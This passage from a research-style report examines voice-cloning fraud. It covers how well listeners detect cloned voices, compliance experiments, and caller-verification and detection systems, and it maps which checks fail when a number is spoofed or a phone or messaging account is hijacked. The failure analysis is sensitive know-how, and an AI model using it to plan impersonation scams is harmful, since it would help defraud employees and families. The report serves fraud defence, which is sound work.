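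In the test of likeness, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some voices might be artificial. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the typical (median) listener said "same person" every time. When one clip was a clone, the typical listener said so 83% of the time. The figure was 11% for two different people with similar voices, so listeners were not just answering "same person" for every pair.

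The clones were good but not perfect. Only 27% of listeners accepted every pair of a real voice and its clone, compared with 59% who accepted every genuine pair. A fraudster who needs a particular employee to believe a particular clone will therefore sometimes fail because of the voice alone.

### How often people recognise a voice as synthetic

Another 300 listeners in the same study heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly labelled 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

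Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners were even less able to tell cloned voices from real ones. They cloned 40 speakers from about four minutes of recordings each and removed background noise and breaths from both the clones and the real clips. Fifty listeners called the clones human 58% of the time and the real voices 62%. A second experiment, with 50 new listeners, added AI voices that were not based on a particular person. These listeners called the clones human 70% of the time, the real voices 72%, and the added AI voices only 39%.

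Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, surveyed 4,100 American adults, who each heard one recording or read one transcript, in most cases of a scam. Their summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, reports that listeners identified AI voices 70% of the time, a higher rate than in the other studies. But listeners were suspicious of real voices too, and recognised them as human only 24% to 46% of the time, depending on the recording.

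Averaging the two success rates corrects for this sort of bias. Someone who guesses, or who calls every voice AI, scores 50%.

| Study | AI voices called AI | Real voices called human | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 61% | 67% | 64% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 42% | 62% | 52% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones with other AI voices present | 30% | 72% | 51% |
| Summary by Heiding and colleagues | 70% | 24% to 46% | 47% to 58% |

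The listeners in the first row did somewhat better than chance, perhaps because they heard examples of both kinds beforehand and the clips kept their natural flaws. The other listeners performed close to chance.

In a smaller study, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 listeners heard scam messages of 10 to 15 seconds. Two men and two ready-made AI voices read the same scripts, with the same "ums" and pauses written in. The listeners were right only 37.5% of the time. Taken at face value, this below-chance score means they heard a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, yet the paper also found that they could hardly tell the voices apart. With only two human speakers, the most likely explanation is that the men sounded artificial when they read out the scripted hesitations. The study is better evidence that hesitations are a poor clue than that people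 generally do worse than chance.

Practice may not help people much in recognizing AI voices. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech but not how well they could identify it. In the survey by Heiding and colleagues, people who often used AI were no better at identifying AI voices than people who never did.

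### From a listening test to a live call

Some differences between these tests and a phone call to a finance employee favour the fraudster. Phone audio hides flaws that a clean clip might reveal. The listeners only had to judge the voice, while the employee is thinking about a payment and may be afraid of annoying the boss. Half the clips in Barrington and colleagues' naturalness tests were clones, but very few of an employee's calls are, so she may never wonder whether a voice is cloned.

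The other voices people hear also affect how they judge a voice. Lavan and colleagues found that listeners called the same real recordings human 81% of the time when the other clips were fairly obvious AI voices, but 62% of the time when the other clips were clones. An employee who has just read a convincing email from the director may be similarly inclined to accept the voice that follows.

Other differences favour the employee. A call usually lasts longer than five seconds, and Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips more accurately. She can also ask a question, and she may have heard the director speak for years, while the listeners in these studies were judging strangers. It isn't obvious how much familiarity helps, because a colleague may notice that the voice is slightly off but may also hear what she expects to hear. In the test of likeness, however, listeners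 had just heard the real voice and could compare against it, which nobody can do during a phone call.

### Experiments on what people do

The survey by Heiding and colleagues also asked whether people would comply with the caller. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might. The share was highest, at 36%, for a story about a sister in distress, told in a cloned voice. The odds of complying with that call were more than five times those for a call about a MasterCard account.

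That doesn't measure the effect of cloning, because the story changed along with the voice. A donation request in a human voice got 33% without the caller pretending to be anyone's relative. The voice in the sister story presumably wasn't that of the listener's own sister, since the researchers would have needed recordings of thousands of sisters. Saying "might comply" in a survey is also very different from sending money.

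The strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive people found the caller, whether or not they thought the voice was AI. This fits the university experiment, where the caller's story was important. But the same people answered the questions about both persuasiveness and compliance, and someone who is ready to comply will naturally call the caller persuasive.

There appears to be no published field test in which employees received calls in the cloned voice of someone they knew. The closest workplace test, reported in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), used AI callers that did not imitate anyone. Volunteers played company staff who held both sensitive and harmless information, and they took calls without knowing that AI was making them or what the callers wanted. The paper calls the rate at which the system extracted sensitive information substantial.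 The volunteers may well have been less careful than real employees would be, because the company and its secrets were imaginary.

Tu and colleagues describe an older experiment in which female co-workers phoned 50 employees and tried to obtain their online-banking usernames and passwords, and 32% of the employees gave them up. The voices were genuine and familiar, so the result gives a rough idea of what a flawless clone might achieve. However, the experiment had no comparison group called by strangers, so it doesn't show how much of the 32% was due to the familiar voice.

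*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) combined a cloned familiar voice with a trusted number. In each of seven pairs of relatives or friends, one person lent their voice for cloning and the other received the call. The researchers found the combination highly persuasive, and participants in both roles thought it would work especially well in a supposed family emergency.

The study shows that people can find such a call believable. But it analysed the experiences of 14 people and reports no comparison with the same voice calling from an unknown number, or an unfamiliar voice calling from the trusted number. Even if all seven recipients had complied, a good story alone might have persuaded them.

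### Whether a trusted number amplifies a cloned voice

No public experiment appears to have varied both the displayed identity and the voice. Separate experiments on each support a modest version of the amplification claim, in which a familiar number gets the call answered and a good clone then usually passes for the person it imitates.

Whether people answer the call could matter a great deal. Suppose that one in ten people who hear a cloned voice will comply with the caller's request, whatever number is displayed. Of 100 people called, ten would comply if all of them answered a familiar number, but only three or four would if 35 answered an unfamiliar one. The familiar number would nearly triple the fraudster's success without making the voice more believable. The gain is probably smaller in CEO fraud, because office staff have to answer strangers and fraudsters often send a message first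 to announce the call.

A stronger claim is that the displayed number makes people believe the voice more once they have answered. The university experiment comes closest to testing this, but it could not even establish that a displayed name by itself increased compliance.

Displaying the right number could make a cloned voice either more or less useful to an impostor. It could help because the impostor wouldn't need the kind of excuse for an unfamiliar number that aroused suspicion at Ferrari. But the number and the voice are both evidence that the caller is the director, so an employee who has already accepted the name on the screen may hardly listen to the voice, and a clone would then add little.

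### An experiment that could settle it

Measuring the joint effect requires four groups of employees, assigned at random, who all receive the same harmless request. These compliance rates are invented.

| | Stranger's voice | Director's cloned voice |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar number | 2% | 6% |
| Director's number | 5% | 13% |

Here the director's number alone raises compliance by three percentage points, and the cloned voice alone raises it by four. If these effects added up, using both would produce 9% compliance. Compliance is 13%, so four people in every hundred comply only because the number and the voice were combined.

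The table shows no amplification if the effects are measured as ratios. The displayed number multiplies compliance by 2.5 and the voice multiplies it by 3, which would together give 15%, more than the 13% in the last cell. Researchers would need to choose their measure before seeing the results. For a company, the number of extra victims is the more useful measure.

The stranger's voice should also be a clone, so that the groups don't differ in sound quality. It is harder to decide who the stranger should claim to be. If a strange voice on the director's line claims to be the director, the mismatch may be so obvious that almost nobody complies, which would make the combination of the director's cloned voice and line look more powerful than it is. Having the stranger claim to be the director's assistant would remove the mismatch, but the groups would then hear different stories. Running both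 versions would show how much the claimed identity affects compliance.

Researchers should also record whether people answered the call separately from whether they complied, and note who checked the request through another channel. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether the displayed number made people more likely to answer or more likely to believe the voice.

The employees could agree months in advance to unannounced security tests, and the director would have to agree to the cloning. The company's own phone system could display the director's name without spoofing a number, as the university's did for its invented department. Prior consent would make people somewhat more alert, but testing them without it can draw complaints, which led the university's ethics board to suspend that experiment's calls for about 12 hours.

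The main obstacle is the number of participants required. To have an 80% chance of detecting the four-point effect in the table, the researchers would need about 1,150 people in each group, or 4,600 in all. Few companies have that many employees who would recognise the same director's voice, so several companies would have to take part, each using its own director's voice.

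## Which checks still work when a phone or account is taken over

A valid signature shows that somebody used a particular key. It identifies a person only if that person alone controls the key and the device that holds it. When an American phone company signs a call, the company holds the key, so the signature identifies the company, not the caller. In an encrypted messaging app, the keys are on the owner's phone and linked computers, so anyone who operates one of those devices can send messages that pass the app's checks.

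Many phones keep keys in a chip that doesn't release them, so an intruder can't copy a key to another machine. But an intruder who controls the phone may still be able to make the chip use the key, and the result is as valid as if the owner had requested it. Requiring a fingerprint each time makes this harder, although the owner relies on the screen to see what they are approving, and the intruder may control the screen too.

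A useful check depends on something the intruder hasn't taken. This is easy when the number is only spoofed, because the owner still has the real phone. Someone who has lost a messaging account can usually still be reached by an ordinary phone call. If the intruder controls the phone, the check has to use another device, another person or something the owner remembers.

### Asking the real phone whether it is calling

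The caller ID check designed by Wang and colleagues automates the call-back. The recipient's phone holds the incoming call and sends a random four-digit code through a brief second call to the displayed number. The caller's phone returns the code over the first call. If the caller has spoofed the number, the code goes to the number's real owner, and the impostor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. The recipient's phone then rings and shows whether the number passed.

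This check needs no certificates and works on the older networks that lose STIR/SHAKEN signatures, but it takes time. The prototypes needed 4.7 seconds between two internet phones, about 13 between two landlines and 29 in the slowest combination. The team built them without help from phone companies and expects a version built into the phone networks to be faster. The caller's side also has to support the check, so at first most genuine calls would not appear as verified.

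*How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) describes a similar check that Google began to release that June. When a contact calls, their phone also sends a silent, encrypted confirmation. If none arrives, the recipient's phone queries the contact's phone and displays a warning if that phone replies that it isn't making a call. If the contact's phone is switched off, it can't reply, so the recipient presumably gets no warning. Both people have to use Google's phone app, so the check doesn't cover calls from an ordinary desk phone. Samsung will build the feature into its own phones later, according to *Google rolls out fake call detection on Android phones* (SecurityBrief US, 2026).

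The feature that Google promotes as protection against cloned voices checks the number, not the voice. If a thief calls from the finance director's own phone, that phone will correctly confirm that it is making the call. The check by Wang and colleagues has the same limit. In their design, an office phone system forwards the code to the right extension, so an intruder who controlled the system could also receive the code.

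### A secret carried in the sound of the call

*CALLSHIELD* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) sends its check through the call's audio, so it needs neither an internet connection nor the phone company's help. Two people first agree on a secret key by some other route, and their phones store it. During a later call, the recipient's phone sends a random challenge. The caller's phone uses the key to compute a response, and the recipient's phone does the same calculation and compares the results. Each call has a new challenge, so an impostor can't reuse a recording of an earlier call.

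The phones hide these messages in the speech as a watermark, a pattern of changes too small for listeners to notice easily. The watermark carries one bit in every 40 milliseconds of speech, or 25 bits a second. The challenge and the response are 128 bits each, but error correction expands each to 511 bits, which take about 20 seconds to send. Sending both takes about 41 of the roughly 55 seconds that a check lasts if nothing has to be repeated. Counting repeats, the average check takes 63 seconds.

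With up to three attempts, the check succeeded 99.2% of the time on clean audio and at least 95% of the time under common distortions. Impostors without the key never passed. The tests used recorded phone conversations and a simulated phone line, so results may be worse on real calls.

Bursts of errors could also defeat the watermark's error correction. At the standard strength, 92% of the watermark's bits arrived correctly on clean audio. If the errors were independent, about 26% of 16-bit messages would arrive intact, but 67% did, so the errors must be concentrated in some stretches of speech. The error correction can repair up to 55 wrong bits in 511, and a bad stretch could exceed that limit even when the average error rate is below it. The paper leaves such bursts to future work.

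Rabhi and colleagues assume that an attacker can spoof the number, clone the voice and fully control the phone that places the call, but doesn't have the secret key and can't take over a call in progress. However, a thief who can operate the director's phone may be able to use the key stored on it. The response also doesn't depend on the words spoken, so the check can succeed even if a program alters an account number later in the call, as IBM's did.

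Every pair of people needs a separate key. A company with 100 employees would need 4,950 keys for everyone to check everyone else, and would have to replace 99 of them whenever someone lost a phone. The design is more practical for a few important pairs, such as a director and each person who can approve large payments.

### Banks that confirm their own calls

A bank can check its own records to see whether its staff are calling a customer. Monzo, a British bank, shows this in its app, along with the employee's name. It warns customers not to believe a caller who blames a technical fault or claims to work for a specialist team that the app doesn't show.

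Monzo's *Making it clear when we’re on a call with you* (2023) cites about 700 fraud reports a month through the feature. On its current advice page, the bank says the feature helps customers avoid 700 fraud attempts a month. That is a stronger claim, since some customers who reported a call would have hung up anyway.

Monzo's customers have to remember to check whether the bank is calling. Revolut (2026) introduced a banner that shows whether a caller is from Revolut when a customer opens its app during a call, including a call in another app. Android users have to turn the feature on, and the company warns that it "does not guarantee complete protection".

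Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes a more automated check. When a call seems to come from a participating bank, Android uses the bank's app to verify that the bank is calling, and ends the call if the app reports that it isn't. Android also ends calls that show a number the bank uses only to receive calls. The first participants were Revolut and two banks founded in Brazil, Itaú and Nubank.

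Google's help page, *Protect yourself from likely scam calls*, describes a stricter rule, under which Android ends the call if the bank can't confirm it. If the bank's systems fail, this rule could make customers lose genuine calls, perhaps including one about a real fraud.

These features can expose an impostor even if the displayed number matches the bank's, because the answer comes from the bank. They offer less protection if the customer's phone is compromised, since an intruder may be able to change what the app displays. If an intruder has broken into the bank's calling system, the app could confirm the intruder's call.

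They also don't help when the caller poses as a relative or a boss. According to ChannelNews' *Google Expands Android Scam Shield For Financial App Calls*, another Android feature warns people who open a financial app during a call, but only if the caller's number isn't in their contacts. An employee who had saved the director's number would therefore get no warning during a call from the director's real phone.

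### Alerts and device lists in messaging apps

A messaging app can warn people when a contact's encryption key changes. In Signal, the chat's safety number also changes, and anyone who has marked the old safety number as verified must approve the new one before sending another message. A thief who registers the director's phone number on another phone should therefore trigger an alert. The director should also trigger one if she buys a new phone and reinstalls the app, and people who see many harmless alerts may stop reading them.

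Linking an extra computer to an existing account doesn't change the safety number, according to Techlore, a privacy site. A fraudster who tricks an account's owner into linking a device can therefore write to the owner's contacts without triggering an alert. In March 2026 Dutch intelligence services described a Russian campaign that took over accounts using this and other methods. Malwarebytes reports that the campaign's targets included senior officials, military personnel and journalists.

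The director can find the extra device in her list of linked devices, but the contacts who receive the false messages can't see that list, so they depend on her to check it.

Members of a shared group can also check whether anyone appears twice in the member list, as the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia targets Signal and WhatsApp accounts in cyber campaign* (2026) advises. The second entry may be a new account that the victim opened after losing the first. It could also have an innocent explanation, so members should ask the person through another channel.

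On 11 August 2026 Signal announced automatic key verification, which reduces the need to compare safety numbers by hand. It uses key transparency, which lets devices check that they have all received the same key for an account. When automatic verification isn't available, such as when a contact has changed numbers, Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* recommends comparing safety numbers by hand. The new check can expose a false key, but it doesn't detect a fraudster on a linked device, who is using the account's real key.

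### Watermarks and signed recordings

A company that sells voice-cloning software can add a watermark to everything its software produces. Finding that watermark in a voice message is good evidence that the voice is synthetic, but its absence means little, because the fraudster may have used software that doesn't add one or the phone line may have damaged it. Rabhi and colleagues compared four earlier watermarking systems and found all of them needed at least about a second of audio and better sound quality than an ordinary phone call provides.

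CallShield's watermark was designed for phone calls but was still fragile. A 16-bit message survived intact 67% of the time on clean audio and never when white noise covered most of the audio. CallShield can request a damaged 16-bit message again during a call, but someone checking a recorded voice message has no way to get it resent.

A signed recording works in the opposite way, by marking speech as authentic. The recording device or publisher signs the file, and anyone can check that nobody has altered it since. This suits a public statement better than a phone call. The signature covers whatever sound reached the microphone, whether it came from a person or a loudspeaker. Someone who controls the director's phone may also be able to sign a new recording with her key.

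### Software that listens for synthetic speech

Detectors judge the sound, so taking over the director's account doesn't help a fraudster get past them. The best ones now do very well on clean recordings. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reports on a test of 28 detectors that the company Podonos runs, using 4,524 English clips, half of them synthetic, averaging just under five seconds. Two detectors from Neural Defend, the company behind the report, got 99.93% right, and 13 systems scored above 95%.

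Neural Defend submitted its own answers, and Podonos scored them against labels it keeps private. The test's real speech comes from three public collections, so developers may have trained their detectors on some of the same recordings. Podonos notes that the test is only in English and that its clips will become outdated as new cloning systems appear.

The other commercial detectors varied widely in the errors they made. Hive's detector missed 30.5% of the synthetic clips. Reality Defender's missed only 3.6% of the synthetic clips it accepted but labelled 53.7% of the real ones as fake. Podonos has prepared versions of the clips that sound like phone calls but had published no results for them by the end of October 2026.

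Phones and apps compress speech and suppress noise, which can remove the traces that detectors rely on. In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) sent real and synthetic speech through seven services, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram. A detector trained on the original audio had an equal error rate (the rate at which the share of fakes missed equals the share of real clips wrongly flagged) of 5.42% on that audio and an average of 13.79% after transmission. Training on matched pairs of original and transmitted clips reduced the average after transmission to 6.77%.

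Realistic training also helped in a project summarised in Fraunhofer AISEC's *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, where training on speech as it sounds over the phone improved accuracy more than using a larger model did. But *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that detectors trained on one kind of artificially compressed speech came to associate the effects of compression with fakes, which probably makes them more likely to reject genuine compressed speech.

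Different compression methods increase different kinds of detection error. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that two methods mainly made detectors worse at recognising real speech, while a third made it harder to catch fakes. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) looked for clues that compression leaves intact. The error rate varied by 3.4 percentage points across seven conditions with only four simple measurements of vowel sound, compared with 13 points with the full set of measurements. The paper doesn't present the four measurements as a competitive detector, but they may help an investigator explain a result in court.

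Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if it screens every call. If 10 calls in 100,000 used a cloned voice, a detector that caught all 10 and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would produce about 100 false alarms, so only one alarm in 11 would be right. If it instead missed 13.79% of the cloned voices and wrongly flagged 13.79% of the other calls, only about one alarm in 1,600 would be right.

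Alarms are right much more often if a company checks only calls that ask for an urgent payment. If 1% of those calls use a clone, about 91% of the first detector's alarms would be right, but still only 6% of the second's. Neither detector would catch a human mimic or a real voice message that a fraudster copied from an old chat.

### Call-backs, code words and a second approver

Calling back helps only if the caller didn't supply the number. In Britain, for example, people who doubt that a call is from their bank can dial 159, which connects them to participating banks.

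*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a scam that a direct phone call exposed. Deborah Del Mastro, a Californian, heard what sounded like her daughter crying. She followed a supposed kidnapper's orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. When her daughter didn't appear at the agreed place, Del Mastro called her directly and learned that she had been at work the whole time. The scammer had told Del Mastro not to speak and to leave the house at once, which gave her little chance to check earlier.

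The best route for a call-back depends on what the fraudster controls. If a suspicious message comes from the director's WhatsApp account, the clerk should make an ordinary phone call, because a WhatsApp call might reach the hijacker. If the message comes from the director's phone, the clerk could try the director's desk phone or assistant. If the clerk's own phone may be compromised, she should borrow a colleague's.

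A code word agreed in advance can still work when a phone or account is taken over, as long as the hijacker can't find it in a note or chat. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor who studies voices, recommends one that only the two people know. Like the Ferrari executive's question about a book, it tests knowledge that a voice clone doesn't provide. An impostor can sometimes trick one relative into revealing the word and then use it on another. Frightened people may also forget it, so a wrong answer shouldn't be the only reason to refuse help.

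Meeting in person avoids the phone. It is slow, but often practical when the director works down the corridor. It doesn't guarantee the payment is legitimate, because the director may have received forged bank details herself.

Approval by a second person can catch that problem too, if that person checks the payment itself and not just the first employee's description of the call. The bank employee in New York had already authorised the $2.85 million transfer when the operations department stopped it. A busy approver who signs whatever a trusted colleague sends adds little protection. The approver should use a separate system and compare the account number with details the company already holds, because one deception can fool both employees if they rely on the same email or video meeting.

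The checks perform differently against the three kinds of deception.

| Check | Spoofed number | Hijacked messaging account | Compromised phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone company's signature | Often catches it | Doesn't apply | Misses it |
| Asking the real phone whether it is calling | Catches it if both phones support the check | Doesn't apply | Misses it |
| CallShield | Catches it | Doesn't apply | Misses it if the intruder can use the key |
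| Bank's own app | Catches a false bank call | Can catch a false bank call, depending on the app | Unreliable on the customer's compromised phone |
| Safety number alert | Doesn't apply | Catches a new registration but misses a linked device | Misses it |
| Speech detector | Depends on the sound | Depends on the sound | Depends on the sound |
| Phone call to the usual number | Catches it | Usually catches it | Misses it if the intruder answers |
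| Code word | Catches it | Catches it unless the word is in a chat | Catches it unless the word is on the phone |
| Meeting in person | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Second approver | Can catch it | Can catch it | Can catch it if the approver uses another system |

### An example with invented figures

Suppose a company receives 10,000 urgent payment requests, and 100 of them (1%) are fraudulent. Of the genuine requests, 95% come with a trusted display, such as the director's name on a saved number. The figures here and below are illustrative.

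If only 5% of the frauds show the trusted display, the chance that a request with the display is fraudulent is about 0.05%. Now suppose that hijacking has become common and 80% of frauds show it. The calculation is then:

(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.84%

Before the clerk looks at the screen, she can estimate the chance of fraud at 1%. Seeing the display now barely changes that estimate, because it appears with 80% of fraudulent requests and 95% of genuine ones.

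She then calls back, a check that confirms 98% of genuine requests. If 10% of fraudulent requests also pass, perhaps because she reaches someone who guesses, the chance that a confirmed request is fraudulent falls to about 0.09%. But if the intruder controls the phone she calls and 90% of fraudulent requests pass, that chance is still about 0.78%.

| What the clerk has seen | Genuine requests remaining | Frauds remaining | Chance of fraud |
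|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
| Trusted display, shown by 5% of frauds | 9,405 | 5 | 0.05% |
| Trusted display, shown by 80% of frauds | 9,405 | 80 | 0.84% |
| The 80% case, then a call-back that 10% of frauds pass | 9,217 | 8 | 0.09% |
| The 80% case, then a call-back that 90% of frauds pass | 9,217 | 72 | 0.78% |

A second approver could still help in the last case. If this person lets through 99% of genuine requests and 20% of frauds, about 14 frauds remain and the chance falls to 0.16%. This assumes the approver doesn't rely on the same phone or on the clerk's belief that the call was genuine. Otherwise, the frauds that fooled the clerk are likely to fool the approver too.

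### What the other signals still contribute

Signing calls and displaying verified numbers are still useful. When spoofing is hard, a fraudster who wants the director's number on the screen has to take over her phone or account first, and she may notice. A missing trusted display can also be a useful warning. In the example with little hijacking, 95 of the 100 frauds lack the display, and about 16% of all requests without it are fraudulent. When 80% of frauds have the display, that share falls to about 4%.

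How much harder this makes fraud depends on how easily the account or phone system can be hijacked. The Hong Kong cases suggest that messaging accounts are easy to hijack, though office phone systems probably are not.

Signals also help investigators. A signature on a call from a hacked office exchange would lead them to the victim company's phone provider, and the company's records might show when the intruder got in. The signature could also cast suspicion on the company at first, which is a good reason not to treat it as proof of who called.

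A person can also replace a compromised key or account, but not a cloned voice. The director can remove an unknown device from her account, and a phone company can block a stolen SIM card. These steps work only after somebody notices the intrusion, and until then the same authentication signals help the fraudster.

### Delay and false alarms

A check that takes a few seconds can run on every call, but one that takes a minute probably can't, and people won't meet in person to approve every invoice. Fraudsters make payments seem urgent so that employees skip the slower checks. A company can reduce this pressure by requiring those checks for new bank accounts and large sums, no matter who asks, so employees don't have to decide whether to doubt their boss.

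False alarms do lasting harm if people come to distrust real voices, because a mother may then not believe a daughter who really is in trouble. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people in an online listening game. The players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as in a similar 2021 study, but accepted only 64.1% of the real recordings as real, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong attribute the fall to growing scepticism, but the choice of real recordings probably changed between the studies too, which may explain part of it.

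The example also gives a rough estimate of the staff time call-backs take. In the version where 80% of frauds have the trusted display and 10% of those pass, the clerk makes 9,485 calls to stop 72 frauds. At ten minutes per call, that is about 22 hours per fraud stopped. The calls also wrongly hold up 188 genuine requests, or between two and three for every fraud stopped. If the intruder answers the phone, the same calls stop only eight frauds, at about 198 hours each.

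An estimate of one fraud in every hundred urgent requests may be far too high for most companies. If the true rate were one in 10,000, stopping one fraud would take about 2,200 hours, or $110,000 at $50 an hour. The checks would still be worthwhile for payments the size of the smallest loss itemised in the New York case (nearly $2.7 million), but not for an invoice of a few thousand dollars.
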